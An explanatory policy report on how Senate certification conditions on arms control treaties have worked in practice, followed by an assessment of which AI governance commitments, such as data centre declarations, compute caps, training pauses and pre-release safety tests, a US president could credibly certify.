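If a violation continues for a year after the president's finding, the president must seek a resolution of support. If the certifications count as findings, this duty began in April 2019 for Russia and Syria, November 2019 for Iran and 2020 for Burma. No president appears to have sought such a resolution. The 2024 report describes in some detail what the United States had done about Iran and Burma, but does not mention the Senate.

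Some other steps in condition 13 also seem to have lapsed. The condition calls for an urgent high-level meeting with the offending government, but American and Iranian officials had last discussed Iran's compliance in 2004, and the United States had not raised the issue with Burma since the 2021 military coup there. It also calls for a challenge inspection, but the department wrote that it would usually try diplomacy first when its concerns arose from declarations or inspection results.

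The United States acted in other ways. It imposed sanctions on an Iranian defence organisation in 2020. In 2021 it led a successful effort at the OPCW against the use of aerosolised sedatives in law enforcement, over the opposition of Russia, China, Iran and Syria. It also belonged to a French-led partnership of 40 countries and the European Union that pressures those who use chemical weapons.

A president could argue that condition 13 never took effect, because its duties begin when the president determines that "persuasive information exists" of certain violations, and a certification under condition 10 is formally a separate act. This argument is weak in Russia's case. The department certified that Russia "retains an undeclared chemical weapons program", which is very close to what condition 13 describes, and it could hardly have done so without persuasive information. If the department's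 certifications count as findings under condition 13, Trump and Biden both failed to carry out a binding condition.

Neither president had much reason to seek a vote, because a resolution of support would have changed nothing and a defeat would have embarrassed the administration without requiring it to withdraw from the treaty.

There were also strong reasons to remain, because a country that leaves the convention can no longer press for investigations as a member or vote on the OPCW's decisions. The convention also gave Syria a way to return to compliance after years of violations. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that is usually hawkish on such matters, wrote in *Syria Acts To Adhere to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) that Syria had taken key steps towards eliminating its remaining chemical weapons assets. It called on the OPCW's members to help Syria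 further and to punish Russia.

### Comparing the three outcomes

| | INF Treaty | New START | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | US withdrawal in 2019 | Expiry in 2026 | Continued US membership |
| Number of parties | Mainly two | Two | 192 in 2023 |
| Military significance | Russia deployed a banned missile, though James Mattis saw no significant advantage in it | No threat to American security, according to the State Department | Repeated use of chemical weapons, but not against American forces |
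| What leaving would allow | Building and testing new land-based missiles | Putting more warheads on existing missiles and bombers | Making weapons that the United States had chosen to give up |
| Allied views | NATO supported the American suspension | NATO's secretary general urged Russia to reconsider its suspension | Many allies worked with the United States against violators |
| President's preference | Trump decided to leave | Biden wanted to stay, and Trump let it expire | Trump and Biden both stayed |

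The number of parties helps explain why the United States stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention. When one of two parties leaves a treaty, the limits end for both, but an American departure from the convention would have left more than 190 countries enforcing it without the United States. The number of parties cannot explain why the United States left the INF Treaty but stayed in New START, because both were essentially agreements with Russia.

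Military significance explains even less. Only the violations of the chemical convention killed people, and they brought no withdrawal.

US decisions fit better with what leaving an agreement would allow the country to do. In 2018 President Trump faced Russian violations of both the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. He left the INF Treaty, which banned a missile the Pentagon was already researching, but stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which banned weapons the United States did not want. This is the most useful of the three comparisons because the president, the year and the main violator were the same, although the agreements had different numbers of parties.

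New START fits this explanation less well. Korda estimated that without limits the United States could deploy about 950 warheads on land-based missiles, 1,920 on submarines and nearly 700 on bombers, or roughly 3,600 in all, while Russia could deploy about 2,600. Leaving would therefore have let the United States add more warheads than Russia, but Biden stayed in the treaty. Korda thought the extra weapons would bring no real advantage and would probably lead Russia and China to build more. The freedom gained by leaving a treaty seems to matter only when a president wants to use it.

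Allied opinion probably affected how the United States left the INF Treaty more than whether it left, since European governments won a 60-day delay only after Trump had announced his decision to withdraw.

The president's own preference may also explain why the United States stayed, but this is harder to test because the main evidence of that preference is often the decision to stay. The evidence is clearest for Biden, who had extended New START two years before the finding against Russia. Trump returned to office days after the State Department's January 2025 report and did not withdraw either, but the treaty had only a year left, so he could wait for it to expire.

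Three cases are too few to separate five explanations, especially when the explanations overlap. For example, the agreement with the most parties also had the ban that burdened the United States least. The cases are also not independent, since Russia was the main offender in all of them and officials dealing with New START had watched the INF Treaty collapse. The cases do show that a finding of violation is not enough to make the United States leave, even when the Senate has attached a trigger clause.

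A violation is not necessary for withdrawal either. The United States stayed in the 1972 ABM Treaty when the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated it. George W. Bush withdrew in 2002, long after Moscow had remedied that violation, because he wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. That makes two withdrawals that let the United States build something its leaders wanted. A proper test would need cases in which a president wanted a banned weapon, could cite a finding of violation to justify leaving, and stayed anyway.

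## What can the Senate do when a certification is withheld or ignored?

The Senate has the most leverage before ratification, when it can make its consent depend on a certification. After ratification it has to rely on funding, publicity, new laws or the courts, and none of these has reliably made an unwilling president do what a condition requires. No president appears to have sought the Senate resolution that condition 13 of the chemical weapons resolution calls for, and none seems to have faced consequences for failing to do so.

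A president who withholds a certification and tells senators that he cannot certify the fact usually gives them the warning they wanted. But if he ignores the requirement, by letting a deadline pass in silence or skipping a required consultation, he breaks the condition and leaves senators uninformed.

### Are the conditions binding?

The Senate's argument resembles contract law. Senators consented to the treaty on stated terms, so a president who ratifies it accepts those terms. Carl Levin said in a May 1997 speech, available on govinfo, that a president who finds a condition unacceptable generally has no choice but to refuse to ratify. Quoting a standard reference work on foreign relations law, Levin also acknowledged that a condition has no effect if it invades the president's constitutional powers, such as the power to appoint officials. The president must then decide whether the Senate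 would have consented without it.

Presidents have relied on that exception. In 1988 Ronald Reagan objected to only one of the Senate's INF provisions, the condition on interpreting the treaty. In his message of 10 June, he denied that a condition could "alter the allocation of rights and duties under the Constitution" (Reagan Library, 1988). But he had exchanged instruments of ratification nine days earlier, and he agreed to do most of what the condition required. He promised to keep the interpretation that his officials had given the Senate, and accepted that their statements were binding if they were authoritative and the Senate had relied on them.

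On 14 May 1997 the Senate voted 100-0 for the CFE Flank Document, which redrew some of the zones in which the treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited Russian tanks and artillery. The resolution, in the Congressional Record (1997), has 14 binding conditions. That day, in *Message to the Senate on Conditions to the Flank Document*, Bill Clinton (1997) objected to seven that he thought intruded on the president's exclusive powers, but promised to carry them out "without prejudice" to those powers. In *Message to the Congress on Conditions to the Flank Document*, also dated 14 May, Clinton (1997) made all five certifications that the Senate required before ratification.

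| Condition | What it required | Clinton's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Certify that NATO's 16 members had jointly denied Russia any new right to station troops abroad | Objected, then certified |
| 3 | Limit American diplomacy in talks between Russia and four of its neighbours | Objected, but promised to comply |
| 4 | Take listed steps after finding a serious violation | Objected, but promised to comply |
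| 5 | Brief Congress and report on each country's compliance | Did not list it among his objections |
| 6 | Certify that the United States would resist changes to the document while others ratified it | Objected, then certified |
| 7 | Certify that later changes to the zones would go to the Senate | Objected, then certified |
| 9 | Certify that any agreement adding parties to the ABM Treaty would go to the Senate | Objected most strongly, then certified |
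| 11 | Certify that other parties knew how the United States read "temporary deployment" | Objected, then certified |

Clinton objected to being told how to negotiate or what to submit to the Senate, but apparently not to reporting what he knew about compliance. This suggests that presidents may accept annual reports more readily than trigger clauses. Condition 4, which is almost a copy of condition 13 of the chemical weapons resolution, calls for the president to seek an inspection or a summit. Both are diplomacy, so a later president could cite Clinton's objection as a reason to skip them. Neither Trump nor Biden appears to have made that argument in public.

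A president can also accept a condition and then read it narrowly. Condition 2 of the chemical weapons resolution barred payments under the convention unless Congress had authorised them and appropriated the money. Clinton replied that he would treat a provision in an appropriations law as the authorisation.

### What the Senate can get before ratification

Condition 9 of the Flank Document resolution shows how much senators can gain when a president needs their votes by a certain date. After the Soviet Union broke up, Clinton planned to accept several successor states as parties to the ABM Treaty without asking the Senate. Senator Jon Kyl argued in the Congressional Record (1997) that this would change the treaty's substance, because a single new member such as Belarus could block amendments that the United States wanted. Levin thought the condition was probably unconstitutional. He pointed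 out that the United States had carried over 35 Soviet-era agreements to Ukraine without a Senate vote, and that Kyl's reasoning would cast doubt on all of them.

The constitutional argument did not decide the outcome. The Senate voted on 14 May, one day before the deadline for the Flank Document to enter into force. The administration had offered to accept a non-binding statement, along with a letter from Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, but Trent Lott refused. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, called the condition unacceptable but voted for the resolution after the administration said it would work out later what to do about the condition. Clinton signed the certification within hours.

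The Heritage Foundation's *The White House End Run (Again) Around the Senate* described Clinton as legally bound by his certification that he would submit the agreement to the Senate. But condition 9 set no deadline, and Clinton left office in 2001 without submitting it.

This kind of leverage also depends on whether the president can make the certification. That is why a supporter of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the debate published on govinfo, called the demand to rewrite two of its articles "a killer, plain and simple". The leverage ends at ratification because the Senate cannot take back its consent after that.

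### Money, hearings and nominations

Withholding money works best when the executive has to spend it to get what it wants. The chemical weapons resolution uses this method by halving American dues to the OPCW. It works much less well against a decision that costs almost nothing, such as sending a diplomatic note to leave a treaty. Withholding money also requires a law, which the House must pass and the president must sign unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto, whereas the Senate can write conditions alone.

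Congress has also tried to restrict treaty withdrawals by limiting spending. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) cites a provision in the defence act for 2020 that barred spending to take the United States out of NATO. That year the House also wanted to bar the Pentagon from spending money to leave the Open Skies Treaty unless the secretaries of state and defence first made one of two certifications. The first was that Russia was in material breach and every other party agreed that it was. The second was that withdrawal served American security and the secretaries had consulted the other parties. The final law dropped the Open Skies spending ban and kept a notice requirement based on the second, easier certification.

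Hearings let senators question officials about a missed certification in public. They are more useful when the administration is embarrassed by the omission than when it is proud of the decision. A senator can also place a hold on a nomination, which means threatening to object if the Senate tries to approve it quickly. A hold suits a small demand, such as an overdue report, because the administration can meet it in a day. An administration is more likely to leave a post empty than to give up a policy, and a determined majority can overcome the hold by using floor time.

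### The courts

Reagan predicted in his 1988 message that the Supreme Court might have the final say on the INF condition. But the Court had already shown in *Goldwater v. Carter* that it might decline to rule on such a dispute. President Jimmy Carter had decided to end a defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed congressional approval. In November 1979 a federal appeals court upheld Carter's decision. Two weeks later the Supreme Court threw out that judgement and had the case dismissed without ruling on whether he needed approval.

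In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), four justices thought the dispute over President Carter's termination of a defense treaty with Taiwan was a political question that courts should not decide. Justice Lewis Powell thought courts could decide such a case, but that this one was premature because Congress had not formally opposed the president. By Powell's reasoning, senators would have a stronger case if the whole Senate had voted that a president had broken a condition than if a few of them sued alone. In *Raines v. Byrd*, decided in June 1997, the Court ruled that individual members generally cannot sue over a loss of legislative power. The losing members included Senator Robert Byrd, who had written the final wording of the INF condition.

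Even a successful lawsuit might not help much. A judge could perhaps order the executive to send an overdue report, but could not sensibly order a president to certify something he believes is false.

### The Open Skies withdrawal

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Senate consented to it in 1993 with two conditions, neither about withdrawal. In the defence act for 2020, Congress required the secretaries of state and defence to tell it, at least 120 days before the United States gave notice of withdrawal, that leaving served American security and that they had consulted the other parties. Trump signed the act in December 2019 but said he would follow the requirement only where it was feasible and consistent with his exclusive powers.

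On 22 May 2020 the secretaries made both statements and told Congress that the notice would go out immediately. They said that Russia had violated the treaty since at least 2011, for example by restricting flights over Kaliningrad. The administration supplied the certification but skipped the wait. Schoenberger's *Engel and Smith Cite Violation of Section 1234 of NDAA* reports that the Democratic chairmen of two House committees objected the same day. The notice still went out.

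Because the administration skipped the 120-day wait, the withdrawal became final on 22 November 2020, before Joe Biden took office. The treaty itself required six months' notice. If the administration had waited until 19 September to give it, the withdrawal would have taken effect in March 2021, two months into Biden's presidency. Biden could have revoked the notice before then, as Abraham Lincoln did after giving notice to leave a treaty on Great Lakes armaments. He might have let it stand, since his administration later chose not to rejoin.

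The administration acted on advice from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) sets out the reasoning:

1. The law addressed the secretaries, but a president must see that his subordinates obey the law, so in effect it made the president wait.
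2. The Constitution gives the president the power to carry out treaties and conduct diplomacy. Using a treaty's withdrawal clause is part of both, so Congress cannot regulate whether or when he does it.
3. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law on passports for Americans born in Jerusalem, because only the president can recognise foreign states. The country needs to speak with one voice on withdrawal too.
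4. No treaty has ever stayed in force because Congress overrode a president who wanted to end it.

The historical argument is weaker than it looks because the office could find no earlier law that tried to delay a withdrawal, so no president had ever had to obey or defy one. Presidents have also followed some congressional orders to end agreements. In 1986 Congress overrode Reagan's veto and told the secretary of state to terminate an aviation agreement with South Africa, and he did. The office answers, correctly, that obeying an order does not make it constitutional, but this makes it harder to draw conclusions from history. The comparison with recognition is imperfect too, because the Court stressed that Congress has no similar power to recognise states, but the Senate does share in making treaties.

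The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* suggests that the claim of exclusive presidential power to end treaties goes beyond what the executive had long maintained. But the Office of Legal Counsel quotes its own 1988 memorandum, which already called that power exclusive. In 2020, for the first time, a president acted on that view against a law in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *OLC*, the office did not publish the opinion containing its full reasoning until December, after the United States had left the treaty.

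### Would a condition have worked better than a statute?

The office had considered a similar requirement in 1979, when senators proposed a reservation to SALT II requiring the Senate's approval before a president could terminate the treaty. It concluded that such a requirement would be unconstitutional in a reservation, a Senate resolution or a statute. A condition requiring the Senate's permission to withdraw would therefore meet the same resistance as the Open Skies law.

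A condition requiring only notice might be easier to defend. The 2020 opinion accepts that Congress may ask for reasonable notice and consultation in return for a benefit it controls, such as a fast vote on a trade agreement, because a president can turn the offer down. The Senate's consent to a treaty is also a benefit a president can decline, so senators could argue that a president who ratified a treaty on those terms had agreed to give notice. Congress imposed the Open Skies requirement 26 years after the Senate had consented to that treaty. The executive would probably object, but this argument is stronger than any the office had to answer in 2020.

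Congress has since passed a stronger statute, the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, which forbids the president to leave NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty* describes it as the only law to prohibit a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally. In Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, a former lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel predicts that the office would use its Open Skies opinion to advise Trump that he could leave anyway. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* treats such laws as evidence that the president's power to end treaties is not exclusive in every case. The statute would at least overcome Powell's objection, since Congress has now formally taken a position.

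### A certification with a built-in consequence

Congress avoided most of this dispute with Iran by attaching a certification to sanctions, which it clearly controls. Barack Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty, so there was no resolution of ratification to carry conditions. Under U.S. Congress' *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015), the president had to determine at least every 90 days whether he could certify that:

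- Iran was transparently, verifiably and fully carrying out the agreement;
- Iran had not committed a material breach, or had cured it;
- Iran had done nothing that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme;
- suspending sanctions was proportionate to what Iran had done and vital to American security.

If Congress did not receive a certification, it had 60 days to introduce a fast-track bill restoring sanctions. The law prescribed the bill's title and text. Only the majority and minority leaders could introduce it, though Senate leaders could name someone to do so for them. Committees had ten working days to consider the bill before losing control of it, the House would debate it for two hours, and the Senate could pass it with a simple majority. The same procedure applied if the president reported a material breach that Iran had not cured.

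Under the Iran law, a president who ignored the certification deadline gave Congress the same opportunity to act as one who announced that he could not certify. New START's condition 2, by contrast, set no consequence if the president failed to certify.

Trump announced on 13 October 2017 that he "cannot and will not" certify, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Iran Strategy*. VOA's *Strengthening the JCPOA* (2017) gives the official reason, which concerned the benefits Iran received from the deal and came under the fourth item. Trump also accused Iran of multiple violations. USIP's *Trump Speech on Iran* reports that Secretary of State Rex Tillerson, asked in an interview whether Iran was in technical compliance or had violated the deal, answered "both" and mentioned an excessive stock of heavy water. International inspectors said Iran was complying, according to the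 news agency JTA.

The fourth item made this confusion possible. The first three are mostly about Iran's conduct, but the fourth requires the president to judge whether the deal is worth what the United States gives up. A president who thought Iran was complying with a bad deal could honestly refuse to certify, and Congress would learn little about Iran from the refusal.

The 60 days ended in mid-December without a bill from any leader. The CFR's *The Iran Deal Saga Continues* calls inaction by Democratic leaders, who said the deal was working, unsurprising. It calls the Republicans' inaction more surprising, though they were busy with a tax bill. The prescribed bill also didn't suit their purpose, because it could only restore the old sanctions, which would have broken the deal, while Trump seemed to want tougher terms. Sokolsky and Miller (2017), in *Trump's Goals for Decertifying Iran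 Deal Remain a Mystery*, thought he was asking Congress for terms that Iran would never accept. Republicans tried to write new "triggers" for sanctions, but The Washington Times (2017) reported that the effort had made no progress.

The two parties also disagreed about whether each further refusal to certify would open another 60-day window. Republicans thought it would, while some Democrats thought Congress had only one chance. The law refers to a missing certification "during each 90-day period", which favours the Republican reading. However, leaders who did not want to use the first window had little reason to want another.

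### Did the deadline cause the exit from the Iran deal?

Trump left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, almost seven months after refusing to certify. The certification deadline may have pushed him towards leaving, because every 90 days he had to state in writing that sanctions relief under a deal he had long attacked was vital to American security. After refusing once, he could hardly certify again without appearing to back down.

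But Trump did not need the certification law to leave the deal. In his October speech he said that American participation could be "canceled by me, as president, at any time", as Eurasia Review's *Trump Blasts Iran As ‘Rogue Regime,’ But Stops Short Of Pulling Out* reported. The deal stayed in force after he refused to certify and Congress did not act. The deadlines for renewing sanctions waivers mattered more. Older laws required the president to keep renewing these waivers for sanctions to stay suspended, and VOA reported in December that the next decision was due in mid-January. Trump renewed them in January but warned that he would not do so again unless European allies agreed to fix the deal. He announced the US withdrawal four days before another renewal was due.

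Those waivers would have forced a decision even if Congress had never asked for a certification. The 90-day deadline probably determined when the public fight began, and it may have delayed the exit by letting Trump condemn the deal in October without leaving it. Trump's opposition to the deal is enough to explain the exit. Five months after leaving the Iran deal, he announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, which had no certification deadline.

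## Which AI commitments could a president certify?

A president can honestly certify that another country is keeping a promise only if American agencies can observe the relevant conduct. Nuclear treaties limited missiles, silos and submarines, which are large and last for years. AI agreements would have to govern work done inside computers. Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. They then run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. The same chips in the same building can be used for both training and inference.

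The table covers five commitments that the United States and a rival such as China might make. The confidence levels are rough judgements of what American agencies could learn about the rival in 2026. A president could usually be much surer about American companies, because Congress can require them to keep records and admit inspectors.

| Commitment | What American agencies would look for | How the rival could hide a violation | Realistic confidence |
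|---|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment and power supply | Spread chips among small or military sites | High for the largest sites, low for small ones |
| Cap training compute | How many chips ran, for how long and on what | Split a run among sites, or describe it as something else | Low from outside, perhaps moderate with inspectors |
| Pause certain training runs | No banned work on chips that are still running | Pass the run off as ordinary research | Low, unless the chips are switched off |
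| Test models for safety before release | Test records and the released model | Test a different version, or use the model without releasing it | With access, fairly high that tests took place, but low that they found every danger |
| Keep humans in control of military decisions | Command procedures and software | Keep a human who approves whatever the software proposes | Very low |

### Tools that exist and tools in development

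*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors must check that a country's declared computing was what it said it was, and that the country did no large-scale computing in secret. The paper describes six kinds of tool that could help.

| Tool | What it could show | Status |
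|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A log of what each chip did | Some features are common, but serious technical and security problems remain |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fit the declared work | In development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to all the work done | In development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Ready to set up |
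| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of a project | Ready to set up |
| Intelligence agencies | Hidden sites, intercepted messages, human sources | In use |

The power meters would be part of a kind of audit. A company would declare the jobs it had run and hand over the code and data in a form that protected its secrets. Inspectors would rerun a sample of those jobs on computers that both countries trusted, to check that they produced the declared results. They would then use the site's electricity consumption to estimate how much computing it had done in total. If the declared jobs accounted for only two-thirds of that total, the company would have to explain the rest. Some technical problems are still unsolved. For example, a company could design code and data to fool the rerun.

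Baker and colleagues think each of the six tools, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. That is optimistic, since their case for the first three (chip features, taps and sensors) rests on plausible designs instead of tested equipment, and they expect countries to be able to get around these tools until engineers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), published nine months later, similarly reports that most of the mechanisms best suited to a treaty still need research, and that those governments could deploy immediately would be of limited use in one.

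For now, a president would have to rely mainly on intelligence agencies and on people willing to report violations. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret military programme would probably choose a small, loyal staff for that reason.

### Declaring large data centres

A declaration is the easiest of the five commitments to check, because a large data centre needs land, electricity and cooling equipment that satellites can see. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI showed how much outsiders could learn about one by studying a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

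The analysts bought commercial satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around each building. They used the number, type and size of those units to estimate how much heat the equipment could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. One group of buildings had so few cooling towers that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Four others could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Some images showed moving fans and vapour over a cooling tower, which suggested that buildings were in use. The analysts then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

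They concluded that the operating chips had the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity. Their 90% range was 36,000 to 141,000. The best estimate was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

This estimate came from outsiders, and intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources. But the top of its range is almost four times the bottom. If China declared 50,000 H100s' worth of chips at Horinger and had installed 100,000, both figures would fall within that range. A president could certify that China had declared the site, but could not certify the declared number of chips without sending someone inside to count them.

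The analysts also used Huawei's own documents. A government that wanted to conceal a data centre would not publish such documents, and could put the chips in a military base, underground or in several ordinary-looking buildings. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that smuggled chips may leave no formal record. The institute favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has reason to want such monitoring to work. Barnett nevertheless acknowledges that a country with no secret chips might still refuse to let a rival inspect its military sites.

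Chip trade records can help fill the gap. A few factories make nearly all the most advanced chips, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* already lists a public database of chip locations estimated from customs and production data. If a country has bought many more chips than its declared sites could hold, inspectors know that some are missing, but not where they are.

If a country formally declared its data centres, any hidden site that agencies found would be more useful as evidence of a violation. Under New START, for example, a single Russian missile outside its declared location was a violation. Without a declaration, finding a new data centre would show only that the United States had not known about it.

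Satellites also cannot show what the chips are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless the companies that supply it have to identify their customers. This matters because Horinger is large enough to train an advanced model, but could instead be used to answer customers' questions. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days.

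### A cap on training compute

A cap would forbid any country to train a model with more than a stated number of operations. Policymakers like this measure because more computing has generally produced more capable models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses the size of the training run as a substitute for the ideal rule, a ban on dangerous AI, because nobody understands the dangers well enough to write that ban.

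Barnett describes how a cap might work. Countries would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Devices at each site would check that nobody was using the chips for a banned training run. Countries would also restrict research that made training more efficient, because it gradually makes any fixed cap useless.

This could happen quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a developer who needs 10²⁶ operations today to reach a given level of ability will need 10²⁶ ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵, in a year and 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, in two years. The last column of the table uses the same speed per chip as the Horinger calculation.

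| When | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | About 32,000 |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | About 5,400 |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 900 |

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million H100s, so 900 of them would be less than 0.005% of the total. Baker and colleagues designed their tools for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Within two years, a country could repeat today's largest permitted run on a scale too small for those tools to cover.

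Barnett cites estimates of the rate of progress that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, which would put the figure after two years between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.8 × 10²². Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. A rate measured on very large runs may therefore overstate what a small hidden site could do. The country would also need to know the new methods, which leading companies try to keep secret.

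Recent disclosures suggest that a cap of 10²⁶ operations would already be too high. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated how much computing the company used, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

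That overestimate suggests that a cap would be hard to monitor from outside. Analysts were wrong about an American company that publishes a good deal about its models, and they would know less about a Chinese military laboratory. Overestimates would also lead to false accusations, because compliant runs would appear to exceed the cap. The US Air Force made this kind of error with Soviet nuclear tests in the 1970s.

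The disclosure started an argument about whether a cap can still work. In the pseudonymous forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing, since these assume that only large, visible sites can train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models might not include the strongest ones, and that matching those could still take 10²⁶ operations or more. Nesov's reading fits Anthropic's wording and would leave a cap some value. But it is partly a guess, because Anthropic has not published training figures for those models, and efficiency gains would gradually reduce that value too.

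Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. McCandlish said that Anthropic had recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, and had earlier treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported a California law. At a sixfold improvement a year, a tenfold reduction offsets only about 15 months of progress. Each reduction also subjects more universities and businesses with harmless projects to the cap, a drawback that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stresses.

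The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors monitor medium-sized training runs below the banned size and test the resulting models. The inspectors could then see how much ability a given amount of computing produced, which would give governments evidence for setting a new limit.

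Some developers would prefer to limit a model's measured performance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pause at agreed levels of "loss", a measure of how well a newly trained model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay within a loss limit and still make a model much more capable. A foreign government would also find loss harder to check than computing, because satellites cannot measure it.

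A president could probably certify today that a rival had no undeclared site on the scale of Horinger, if the intelligence agencies agreed. Certifying that nobody in the rival country had exceeded a cap of 10²⁶ would require inspectors, working sensors and good records of where the chips were. Compliance with a cap of 10²⁴ would be almost impossible to certify.

### A pause on certain training runs

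Companies have started to make such promises themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out voluntary steps by Anthropic, the company Amodei heads. According to Nesov, one was to delay a large training run until January 2027. An outsider watching Anthropic's data centres would probably not have noticed the delay, since the company could use the same chips for other work.

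This makes a pause harder to monitor than a cap on data centres or chips. Inspectors would have to establish that one kind of work was not happening while similar work continued alongside it. Figures on computing spending suggest that a banned run would be easy to hide among other work. According to Epoch AI, the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments and other development work. A company could therefore cancel some experiments and carry out a banned run of normal size without using more electricity.

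How hard the pause would be to certify would depend heavily on its wording. If it covered training runs above a certain size, inspectors could use the same methods as for a cap. If it covered runs meant to produce models that can do AI research, inspectors would have to judge the developer's purpose from code, data and interviews. American officials already find purpose difficult to judge when a country fails to declare nuclear material.

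Inspectors could be much more confident if the chips were off. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. But companies would then lose the income from running existing models, so a government would have to be very worried about AI to agree. Even then, inspectors could confirm only that the chips they knew about were off.

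Company records could provide a partial answer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how a company divides its computing among different uses, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to check them. An American president could rely on figures checked this way for American companies if the law required them. They would be much less persuasive from a Chinese company whose evaluators answered to the Chinese government.

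Breakout would also be faster than under a nuclear treaty. Russia would have needed to load warheads onto missiles at many bases to exceed New START's limits by much. Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than three days if its owner could run one job on every chip at normal efficiency. Such a run would finish before agencies could detect it or the president could consult the Senate.

Destroying a trained model would not restore the previous position because, as Barnett points out, a country could never prove it had deleted every copy. The files of the largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. By contrast, the INF Treaty's inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy an SS-20 missile and know that it was gone.

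### Safety tests before release

A model's release is usually public, so agencies would know when it happened. They would still need to establish whether the company had tested the model first, whether the tested model was the one it released, and whether the tests were adequate.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example of a test for whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators ask people without expertise to simulate the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. Dated records of such a test would be fairly good evidence that it had taken place.

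A company could still cheat by testing one version and releasing another. Checking for this mostly means identifying which model, code and data the company used, and Baker and colleagues expect that the same tools could do this for many rules. A company could also use a model internally without releasing it. If the danger is that a model will speed up AI research or help a government's hackers, internal use may matter more than release, and an agreement that covered only release would miss it.

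Outside evaluators have had some access to American companies. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had let it publish its main conclusions about risk but had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. METR added that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

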